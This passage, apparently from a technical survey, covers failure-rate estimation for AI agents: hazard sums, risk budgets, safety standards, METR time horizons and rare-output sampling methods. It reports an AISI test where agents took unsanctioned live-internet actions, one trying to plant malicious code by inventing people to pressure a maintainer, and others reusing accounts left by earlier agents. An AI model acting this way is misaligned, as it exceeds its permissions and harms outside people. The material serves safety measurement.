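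Both directions have short proofs. The chance of surviving $n$ steps is the product of $1-h_t$ over those steps. Since $1-h \leq e^{-h}$, this product is at most $e^{-(h_1+\cdots+h_n)}$, which goes to zero if the hazards have an infinite sum. If the sum is finite, then from some step onwards the remaining hazards add up to less than 1/2. An agent that reaches that step has a chance of more than 1/2 of never failing afterwards. It has a positive chance of reaching it, because there are finitely many earlier steps and it can survive each of them.

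| Hazard at step $t$ | Survives 1,000 steps | Survives a million | Survives a billion | Survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.368 | below $10^{-434}$ | practically 0 | 0 |
| $0.001/t$ | 0.993 | 0.986 | 0.979 | 0 |
| $0.001/t^2$ | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

The hazard $0.001/t$ has an infinite sum, so an agent with this hazard fails eventually with probability one. But the sum grows so slowly that the chance of survival falls to one half only after about $10^{301}$ steps. An agent that had taken a billion steps a second since the Big Bang would still have a 94 percent chance of never having failed.

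A constant hazard, however small, makes eventual failure almost sure. An agent has a constant hazard if nobody updates it and it keeps meeting the same mix of situations. Failure is still almost sure if the hazard varies with the situation, as long as it stays above some fixed positive number. An agent that samples from the full softmax distribution, has a finite context window and never stops running will therefore almost surely write any given forbidden command eventually if nothing blocks it. A model with the same sampling method and a finite context window almost surely ends its text for the same reason.

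An operator with a time limit should add up the hazards within that limit instead of asking whether the infinite sum is finite. Suppose one agent has a constant hazard of $10^{-12}$ per action and a second has a hazard of $0.001/t^2$ at action $t$. Only the first agent will almost surely fail if it runs forever, but over a million actions it fails with probability one in a million, compared with about 0.0016 for the second. The first agent is less likely to fail than the second over any run of up to about 1.6 billion actions.

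### An agent that has to try everything

Some learning agents are given goals that they cannot achieve while keeping the sum of their hazards finite. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study reinforcement learners, which learn by trial which actions bring the most reward. Much of the theory assumes that a learner can get from any state back to any other, so every mistake can be repaired. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption. Their environments can follow any probabilistic rule that a program could compute, and may contain traps.

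An agent is asymptotically optimal (in the strong sense) if, in every such environment, the value of its behaviour approaches the best achievable value with probability one. "Value" means expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less, scaled so that the maximum is 1. The best achievable value is that of the best policy from the agent's present position, so an agent that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal if no policy could do better from inside the trap. This is a much weaker requirement than doing as well as was possible from the start.

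The theorem also assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action makes the value approach 1. Under these assumptions, for any event, an asymptotically optimal agent almost surely either causes the event or loses access to it. The agent has access to an event if recognisable opportunities keep recurring in which some computable plan would bring the event about within a fixed number of steps, with probability at least some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. The paper's title refers to the case where the event is the agent's own destruction.

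The main step of the proof is to show that the agent must try everything. Suppose there is a one-step plan that it tries $n$ times and then never again, although the opportunity keeps coming up. Consider a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the plan's next use, and from then on gives the maximum reward forever. The agent never uses the plan again, so its experience would be the same in both environments. In the second environment, the best policy is to try the plan once more, which has value 1, while the agent's own value stays below 1 because there is no heaven. The agent therefore repeatedly falls short of the optimum, which contradicts its guarantee. The argument extends to longer plans by induction.

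So if destruction stays accessible, the agent infinitely often tries a plan that could destroy it. Each separate attempt destroys it with probability at least $\varepsilon$, so it survives $n$ attempts with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero. The attempts may become rarer, so that the average hazard per step shrinks towards zero, but the total hazard is still infinite.

The theorem is less grim than its title for two reasons. First, "incapacitated" may be too strong a word for some agents. Cohen and colleagues use it for any agent that can no longer reach its own destruction. They argue that even a person with a pen has the means to harm themselves, so removing every such means removes a great deal else. They concede that the word doesn't suit a chess-playing agent, and it may not suit an office agent whose operators have removed the delete command. Second, the proof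 gives no date. As the hazard $0.001/t$ shows, a failure that is almost sure in the long run can be very unlikely within any period an operator cares about.

The theorem gives designers a reason to be careful about demanding asymptotic optimality in every environment. AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward under its own beliefs, can leave questions about its environment unsettled. In one of the paper's examples, one action always pays 1/2. Another pays nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or it may never pay. A Bayesian agent does well to test the uncertain action at the start. If a test at step 100 fails, the agent gives a probability of 102/103 to the action never paying, and another test would give up more reward than it could expect to gain. If the action starts to pay at step 200, the agent will never know. It is not asymptotically optimal, so the theorem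 does not imply that it will be destroyed.

### An agent that avoids unprecedented events

In Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, the agent gives up the search for the best policy and gets a safety bound for all time in return. It has a mentor, such as a human, who can choose an action on its behalf. It also has a list of possible models of the world, each with a probability that it updates by Bayes' rule. At every step it does the following:

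1. It takes the most probable world-models, in order, until together they hold more than a fraction $\beta$ of its belief.
2. It looks for the policy whose expected reward in the worst of these models is highest.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates how well the mentor would do. If the result beats the worst-case value from step 2 by more than a random positive margin, or if that worst-case value is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

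Take any event $E$ that has never happened, such as the deletion of a company's last backup. The theorem bounds the probability that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time by an action of its own:

$$P(\text{the agent ever causes } E \text{ first}) \leq \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

Here $w_E$ is the agent's prior probability for the world model that agrees with the true one until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

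In the proof, the gloomy model makes the same predictions as the true model until $E$ happens, so observations before then cannot lower its probability relative to the true model's. While its probability stays above $1-\beta$, step 1 must keep it in the set, because the excluded models have a total probability below $1-\beta$. While it is in the set, any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either chooses an action with a higher worst-case value or hands over to the mentor.

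So the protection can fail only if misleading observations ever lower the gloomy model's probability from $w_E$ to $1-\beta$. The inverse of the true model's probability never rises on average, so the probability of such a drop is at most $(1-\beta)/w_E$, by the argument that McIver and colleagues use to bound the chance that a supermartingale reaches a high threshold. The bound covers the agent's whole lifetime, however long. If the mentor never causes $E$, the agent has a positive chance of avoiding it for ever, so by the finite-sum criterion its hazards have a finite sum.

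Suppose that $w_E$ is one in a million and the designer accepts a 1 percent chance of the event. Then $1-\beta$ must be at most $10^{-8}$, so the agent must consider models that cover 99.999999 percent of its belief. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first. This would raise the probability of the true model, and with it the probability of the gloomy model, so the agent could be less pessimistic.

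The theorem is attractive because the designer doesn't have to describe the event or even think of it. But it needs strong assumptions. The true world must be on the agent's list, the true rewards must never fall below some fixed positive number, and a program within the time and memory limits of the listed models must be able to recognise the event. The mentor must also be trustworthy, because the bound does not cover what the mentor does. No one can run such an agent on a rich list of world-models, because the calculations are intractable. At best, one could build an approximation and hope that some of the guarantee still holds.

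The pessimistic agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. It can also outperform the mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and another with reward 1/2, the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time. But it may never find out whether some untried plan would be better still, which is why the two theorems do not conflict.

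### Dividing a risk budget

Most designers will have a fixed period of service and no proof that their agent's hazard is falling. They can work backwards from the total risk they accept:

1. Choose the largest acceptable probability of even one failure during the period.
2. Estimate the number of runs in the period, erring on the high side.
3. Fix the maximum number of actions per run, and have the software enforce it.
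4. Divide the total by the number of runs and then by the number of actions per run.

A budget of 1 percent over a million runs of 100 actions allows each action to fail with probability

$$\frac{0.01}{10^6 \times 100} = 10^{-10}.$$

The division is valid even if failures are correlated, because the expected number of failures is always the sum of the individual probabilities. Here that sum is at most $10^8 \times 10^{-10} = 0.01$. The probability of at least one failure cannot exceed the expected number, since each history with a failure adds at least its own probability to that number.

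The formula $1-(1-h)^n$ assumes that failures are independent. With $h = 10^{-10}$ and $n = 10^8$, it gives 0.995 percent. If all failures came from a single fault that made either every action fail or none, the chance of any failure would be only $10^{-10}$. If no two actions could both fail, it would be 1 percent.

The formula is less accurate when the risk is large. Suppose an agent processes a million records, and exactly one is corrupt, but nobody knows which. The corrupt record will make the agent crash. Each record has a one-in-a-million chance of being the corrupt one. The independence formula gives a 63 percent chance of a crash, but a crash is certain.

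Correlation still matters when the designer estimates the probability that each action fails, because the estimate has to cover bad circumstances as well as ordinary ones. If there is a 1 percent chance that an attacker finds a message that reliably makes the agent fail, that chance alone uses up the whole budget. A failure rate measured on ordinary traffic would not include it.

The shares need not be equal. If only two of the 100 actions in a run can delete anything, and the budget is for deletions, those two can have $5 \times 10^{-9}$ each. The designer can also start from a known hazard and calculate a time limit. At a constant hazard of $10^{-8}$ per action, a 1 percent budget lasts for a million actions, or 10,000 runs of 100. After that, somebody has to stop the service, improve the agent or agree to more risk. For a service without a planned end, the designer could allow 0.5 percent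 in the first year and halve the allowance each year after that. The total never exceeds 1 percent, but the hazard per action also has to halve every year if the workload stays the same.

Failures of different severity need separate budgets. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score an agent's safety by multiplying its rate of rule violations by their average severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high. By this measure, an agent that commits a minor violation in 4 percent of tasks is as safe as one that commits a grave violation in 1 percent. Over 1,000 tasks, that could mean forty badly sorted files or ten deleted databases, and few operators would be indifferent between the two. The researchers keep the safety score out of their overall reliability score because, they argue, an average would hide rare catastrophes.

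### Limits in aviation and industry

Aviation regulators set their best-known limit by dividing up a risk budget. They started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Roughly a tenth of those accidents came from failures of the aircraft's systems, which left $10^{-7}$ per hour for all systems together. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible failure conditions that would be catastrophic, and allowed each $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. They acknowledge in their guidance that the hundred is arbitrary. Less severe conditions have looser limits, $10^{-7}$ for hazardous ones and $10^{-5}$ for major ones.

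Rabanser and colleagues summarise the top limit as a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Readers could take this as a limit for the whole aircraft, which would be a hundred times stricter than the regulators intended.

Under section 25.1309 of both the American and the European rules for large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable and must not result from any single failure. If a part's failure alone would bring the aircraft down, an engineer cannot get the part approved merely by calculating that it fails once in a billion hours. The single-failure requirement protects against mistakes in the calculation, which are hard to rule out because testing cannot confirm a failure rate that low.

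The same requirement would rule out an agent that can destroy the only copy of a database with one badly chosen command, however small the estimated probability. An independent backup would help. If the agent and the backup each fail with probability $10^{-5}$, the chance that both fail is $10^{-10}$ only if the failures are independent. The sum of the two probabilities, by contrast, is an upper bound on the chance that at least one fails, whatever the correlation. A second copy of the same language model, checking the first one's commands, may well be fooled by the same message.

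IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, defines four safety integrity levels. It has two scales, one for functions needed no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and one for functions in frequent or constant use.

| Level | Seldom needed: probability of failing when needed | Frequent or constant use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
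| 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

Summaries of this standard are misleading when they omit the unit. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, describe level 4 as a dangerous failure probability below $10^{-5}$. For a function that is rarely needed, level 4 starts below $10^{-4}$. For a function in constant use, $10^{-5}$ per hour is the upper limit of level 1, the least demanding of the four levels.

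Comparing an agent with these limits requires converting its failure rate to failures per hour. If the agent with an allowance of $10^{-10}$ per action takes 500 actions an hour, it is allowed $5 \times 10^{-8}$ failures per hour. That is within level 3, but fifty times the aviation limit for one catastrophic condition. Even an agent that met the aviation limit would not be acceptable in a cockpit if it sampled its actions, because according to Rabanser and colleagues, the US aviation regulator requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically.

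### One model at two thresholds

AI agents are very far from such figures on difficult work, and their ratings depend heavily on the threshold even when it is much lower. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they can do, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR measures how long each task takes a skilled human, then fits a curve to the model's results that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 percent, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80 percent.

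METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours (The Decoder, *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*). The estimate is imprecise because only five of the 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or more. The model's 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

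Mythos Preview could do tasks that take a person an eight-hour working day if the success threshold was 50 percent, even at the bottom of the confidence interval, but not if it was 80 percent. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when a model would reach 80 percent success on tasks of that length. The median expert gave even odds that it would happen by 2030, and the median forecaster with a strong record answered 2028.

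The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected to the excitement over the 16-hour figure. He argued that 50% is an arbitrary and low bar, and that we can learn nothing about reliability from a graph drawn at that level. He is right about the level. METR's reply, in effect, is that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher reliability to grow in the same way. Rabanser and colleagues, however, tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose. The two findings can both be true, because Rabanser and colleagues measure properties such as consistency between runs separately from success, whereas a time horizon is a measure of success.

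METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. If the chance of success keeps following a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, horizons of 16 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80% imply about four minutes at 99%. This gives a rough idea of how much a stricter threshold might shorten the horizon, but the figure is unreliable because the 16 hours is itself only a lower bound and the shape of the curve is least certain at its ends.

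A 50 percent success rate can combine tasks that an agent always completes with tasks that it always fails. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50 percent horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying therefore could not raise the share of tasks it completed above about two thirds. If each attempt had instead been an independent coin toss, three attempts would have produced at least one success 87.5 percent of the time.

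These figures for Mythos Preview are no longer METR's latest. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a new round of evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task was to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

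A time horizon also counts all failed attempts equally, whether the agent gave up or wiped the disk. An operator who has set a limit on deletions can't get the probability of a deletion from METR's curve. That probability could be far smaller than the 20 percent failure rate at three hours, and it has to be measured separately.

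## Estimating rare failure rates from samples

An agent that gets through 1,000 test runs without a failure may still fail once in every 1,000 runs. If each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, then $n$ runs all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$ this is about 0.37, so a clean test would be no surprise. For $p = 0.003$ it is about 0.05. By convention, the 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean test would have had only a 5 percent chance:

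$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about $-3$. An operator who wants to claim a failure rate below one in a million therefore needs about three million runs without a failure. A test plan that allows one failure needs 4.7 million runs, and one that allows two needs 6.3 million.

The 95 percent is a property of the test rather than of the agent. If twenty agents all fail at a rate of exactly $3/n$, then on average one of them will pass a test of $n$ runs without a failure. A developer who tests twenty versions and publishes only the clean result has shown very little. The bound also assumes that the test runs resemble real use, that the tester notices every failure, and that the agent stays the same afterwards. If the model or system prompt changes, the developer has to start counting runs again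 from zero, unless they can argue that the change doesn't affect the failure in question.

### Why testing cannot establish very low rates

Showing by testing that software meets the aviation limit of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour for one catastrophic condition would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded from such arithmetic that nobody can measure the reliability of life-critical software by running it. Redundancy doesn't avoid the problem, because confirming that two programs fail independently would take as much testing as measuring their joint failure rate directly.

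Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. Suppose a tester starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $n$ clean runs, the probability that the next $n$ runs are also clean is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{2n}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{2n+1} \approx \frac12.$$

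After a period of testing without failures, the odds of another failure-free period of the same length are even. Confidence in a much longer one must come from other evidence, such as a proof or a very simple design.

AI agents are easier to test in bulk than aircraft, because an operator can run many copies at once. Under the risk budget worked out earlier, each action may fail with probability $10^{-10}$, and confirming that rate would take 30 billion actions without a failure. At 500 actions an hour, 10,000 copies would need about 250 days, which is expensive but possible. It would be harder to give all those copies realistic and varied work, and to check 30 billion actions for failures. Testing works well for a threshold of one failure in 10,000 runs, because 30,000 runs without a failure are enough to confirm it.

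### An interval for failures that have happened

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026, using seven models as agents. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet in 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

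The observed rate is $\hat p = 10/122$, or 8.2 percent. A common way to put an interval around such a figure is Wilson's formula, with $z = 1.96$ for 95 percent confidence:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

This gives 4.5 to 14.4 percent. The interval contains every rate $p$ that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed 8.2 percent, with the standard error calculated from $p$. The more familiar formula calculates the standard error from $\hat p$ instead and gives 3.3 to 13.1 percent. It breaks down when no failures are observed, because the standard error is then zero and the interval contains only a failure rate of zero, however small the sample.

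The pooled figure hides large differences between models. AISI counted 19 separate unsanctioned actions. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the split by runs must be as follows:

| Agent's model | Runs with unsanctioned action | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
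| Five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The last row describes this set of tests and not any particular agent, because no operator uses a mixture of 35 percent Mythos 5, 29 percent GPT-5.6 Sol and 36 percent other models. Even the estimate for Mythos 5 is less certain than its interval suggests, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The 43 runs therefore contain less information than 43 independent runs would.

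The conditions were also unusually permissive. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests and actions. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, though agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The interval is useful for planning more tests of this kind, but it does not give a failure rate for the public versions of these models.

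### Succeeding eight times in a row

An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of runs may still be too unreliable for work where every run must succeed. If runs are independent and every task is equally hard, it succeeds on eight runs in a row with probability $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. To have a 90 percent chance of eight successes in a row, it would need a success rate of about 98.7 percent on each run.

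The probability of succeeding on all eight attempts is lowest, at 0.43, when every task is equally difficult. If the agent instead always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth, it succeeds on all eight attempts at 90 percent of the tasks. A user would much prefer this second agent, because one trial run of each task shows which tasks to give it, even though both agents have the same average accuracy.

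Rabanser and colleagues therefore ran each task several times and scored consistency separately from accuracy. If an agent succeeds at a task in a fraction $\hat p$ of runs, its outcome consistency is $(2\hat p-1)^2$. This is 1 for a task that it always completes or always fails, 0.64 at a success rate of 0.9, and 0 at 0.5. With few runs, the score is too high on average. An agent that succeeds independently with probability 0.5 on each run would have an expected score of 0.2 with five runs, instead of 0.

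Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Robustness is the share of its accuracy that an agent keeps when tools fail, data arrive in a different format or the user rewords the instructions. Predictability measures how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. The overall score lagged behind accuracy in their tests on two benchmarks, and they single out consistency and predictability as most in need of work. An agent that always fails gets full marks for outcome consistency, so the overall score should be read together with accuracy.

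This average excludes safety, which is scored separately, but the safety score can still make a rare disaster look minor. An agent that does catastrophic harm in 1 percent of tasks, and none in the others, scores 0.99. Such an agent is also hard to detect with a benchmark. By the $3/n$ rule, 300 tasks without a violation only show that the violation rate is probably below 1 percent.

### Ten thousand answers to the same request

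Most safety tests put many different requests to a model and collect one answer to each. In the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B mentioned earlier, Angell and colleagues instead collected 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. The experiment also covered four other small models. The requests came from the StrongREJECT benchmark and contained none of the tricks people use to get round a model's training. A separate model, the judge, scored each answer for harmfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

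| Model | Requests answered harmfully: most probable answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The first column comes from always picking the most probable token, and the second from random sampling at temperature 1, so the increase reflects the change of method as well as the number of answers. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples per request the order reversed. A buyer who compared the two on single answers could have picked the model that answers more requests harmfully when sampled many times.

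Even with over three million answers per model, this experiment gives little information about any single request. For the 26 percent of requests that Llama-3.1-8B never answered harmfully, 10,000 samples give only an upper bound of about 0.0003 on the probability of a harmful answer. For the others, the relative standard error of an estimate is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, where $np$ is the expected number of harmful answers. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.001 with a 95 percent interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. Estimating a probability of $10^{-4}$ with a relative standard error of 10 percent would require 100 harmful answers, or about a million samples, for a single request.

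### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces this cost by drawing answers from a different model that misbehaves more often, then correcting for the difference. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the target model gives answer $x$, and $Q(x)$ the probability that the other model, called the proposal, gives it. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. The target's probability of a harmful answer is

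$$p = \sum_x P(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,h(x),$$

so one can draw $k$ answers $x_1, \ldots, x_k$ from the proposal and use the estimate

$$\hat p = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Suppose the target gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the proposal does so half the time, and both give the same harmful answers in the same relative proportions. Each harmful answer then has weight $P/Q = 0.0002$. A hundred draws from the proposal contain about 50 harmful answers, so the estimate is about $50 \times 0.0002/100 = 0.0001$, with a standard error of about 10 percent. Sampling directly from the target would need a million draws to reach the same standard error.

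A real proposal never matches this closely. Angell and colleagues build theirs by activation steering. They record the target's internal activations on harmful and harmless examples, take the difference between the two averages, and add a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes, which makes the model less likely to refuse. To keep the proposal close to the target, they can mix the two models' token probabilities, or use the steered model only for the first few tokens and let the target finish the answer. After the switch, $P$ and $Q$ give each token the same probability, so only the first few tokens affect the weight. They choose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point on a tenth of the requests, then use those settings for all of them.

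The estimate is unbiased if the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the target can, but it can be too low nearly every time. Suppose the target gives one sort of harmful answer with probability $10^{-5}$ and another with probability $9 \times 10^{-5}$, while the proposal gives the first half the time and the second only once in 10,000 draws. In 500 draws, there is a 95 percent chance that the second sort never appears, which leaves the estimate near $10^{-5}$, ten times too low. In the remaining cases, it is usually about 18 times too high. An engineer who runs the method once will therefore probably get an estimate that is far too low, with no sign of the error. A steered model that misbehaves in a different style from the target could cause this problem.

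In the experiments, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples while using a tenth to a twentieth as many, including for probabilities around $10^{-4}$ with 500 samples. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, where it reduced the number of samples most when the behaviour was rarest. Angell and colleagues left out the requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answers, because there was nothing to compare with. Some of their estimates are as low as $5 \times 10^{-12}$, which no practical experiment could confirm.

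Such small probabilities depend on the exact wording of the prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning and without trying to defeat the refusals. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst rewrite. If 26 users each chose a different phrasing from the original and its 25 rewrites, the worst one alone would bring the average probability to at least 0.7 percent. Even an accurate estimate for a single prompt is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate in deployment.

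Estimates for many prompts are more useful. If a fraction $F$ of prompts have a harm probability of at most $\tau$, then among $n$ new prompts from the same source, at least one exceeds $\tau$ with probability $1-F^n$. Angell and colleagues estimated $F$ from 30 percent of the rewrites and predicted the worst cases in the other 70 percent well. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts rewrites of the same request in both groups. Real users would also ask about things the dataset doesn't cover.

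All these figures depend on the judge. If it misses half of the harmful answers, the estimate is half what it should be, which hardly matters when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. False alarms matter more. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a model with a true failure rate of one in a million will look about a hundred times more dangerous than it is, and about 99 percent of the flagged answers will be harmless. For very rare failures, somebody therefore has to read the flagged answers. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason at length. They sketch an extension to conversations that multiplies together a weight for each turn. If the weights for 20 turns are each off by a factor of 2 in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of about a million.

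### Rare inputs

A model that always picks its most probable token makes no random choices, but it can still fail on rare inputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study how to estimate the probability that a model produces a certain output on a precisely specified distribution of inputs, when that probability is too small for random sampling. One reason they give for studying this is that an input that is rare in testing may be common in deployment, especially if an attacker chooses it. Another is that a model might behave well until its inputs indicate that it is no longer in training.

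They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions made of independently drawn tokens, such as random hexadecimal strings or Spanish words in no particular order. The rare event was that a given token came out on top. They ran each model on $2^{32}$ inputs, about 4.3 billion, to find the true probabilities, and chose tokens with values between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method then had a budget of only $2^{16}$ runs, or 65,536. They compared two approaches:

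- Importance sampling over inputs. The method uses the model's gradients to find input tokens that raise the target token's score, draws more inputs containing them, and corrects with weights as before.
- Extrapolation from activations. The method records the model's last internal vector for $n$ ordinary inputs and splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and recombines them in all $n^2$ ways, which turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

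Importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both beat random sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it doesn't have to find a bad input. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Nobody can find an input that produces a given hash value, but we can easily estimate how often that value occurs by treating the output as random.

When importance sampling finds no bad input, it returns an estimate of exactly zero, which is the worst possible answer for a safety test. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule can't handle zeros, so they first adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a real user doesn't have the true probabilities, since those are what the method is supposed to find. Their own scoring rule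 stays finite at zero. For a true probability $q$ and an estimate $r$, the penalty is

$$\int_q^r (t-q)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt,$$

rescaled so that errors on rarer events count as much as errors on commoner ones. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite, and $\alpha$ sets the relative cost of guessing too low. At $\alpha = 1.5$, an estimate ten times too low costs about the same as one ten times too high. At $\alpha = 2$, which with $\varepsilon = 0$ is Wu and Hilton's rule, the penalties are about 6.7 and 1.4.

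Parulekar and Liu also adapt multilevel splitting, a method from physics that breaks one very rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. Let $s$ be a score that measures how close the model is to failing, with failure at $s \geq L_K$, and let $L_1 < L_2 < \cdots < L_K$ be a series of levels. Then

$$P(s \geq L_K) = P(s \geq L_1)\cdot P(s \geq L_2 \mid s \geq L_1)\cdots P(s \geq L_K \mid s \geq L_{K-1}).$$

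If each factor is 1/10, nine levels are enough for a probability of $10^{-9}$, and each factor needs only a modest sample. In their version, the score is the gap between the target token's score and that of its strongest rival, and the algorithm works on internal activations instead of text:

1. Draw a population of activations from a distribution fitted to ordinary inputs.
2. Set the next level so that a certain share of the population is above it, and discard the rest.
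3. Copy the survivors to restore the population, then move each copy about at random, rejecting any move that takes it below the level.
4. Repeat until the target token comes out on top, and multiply the shares together.

No method was best under both penalties. With equal penalties for high and low estimates, splitting beat all the older methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with extrapolation on the two-layer model. When low estimates were penalised more, extrapolation beat splitting because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice should depend on how harmful each kind of error is. An auditor looking for catastrophic failures may reasonably prefer a method that overestimates, while a team that has to investigate every alarm may not. But a method that always overestimates can't help that auditor approve a system that is safe enough.

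These experiments are far from deployed agents. The models have only four layers, while even Llama-3.1-8B has 32, and the event is a single token after a string of unrelated tokens. Splitting may also find activations that no actual text would produce. Parulekar and Liu say their estimates are not a form of certification. Even the "true" probabilities are sampling estimates subject to the $1/\sqrt{np}$ rule. At a probability of $10^{-9}$, 4.3 billion runs contain only about four occurrences, so the relative standard error is 48 percent.

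### Learning a Markov chain from an agent's logs

An agent's failure often takes many steps, and the earlier ones may be common enough to measure. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, use this to predict violations while an agent is running. Their example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. The method has three stages:

1. An expert chooses yes-or-no questions about the situation, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state, and the expert marks some states as unsafe and some transitions as impossible.
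2. The software counts transitions in logs of past runs. If the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and turned it on next in 31 of them, that transition gets a probability of about 17 percent.
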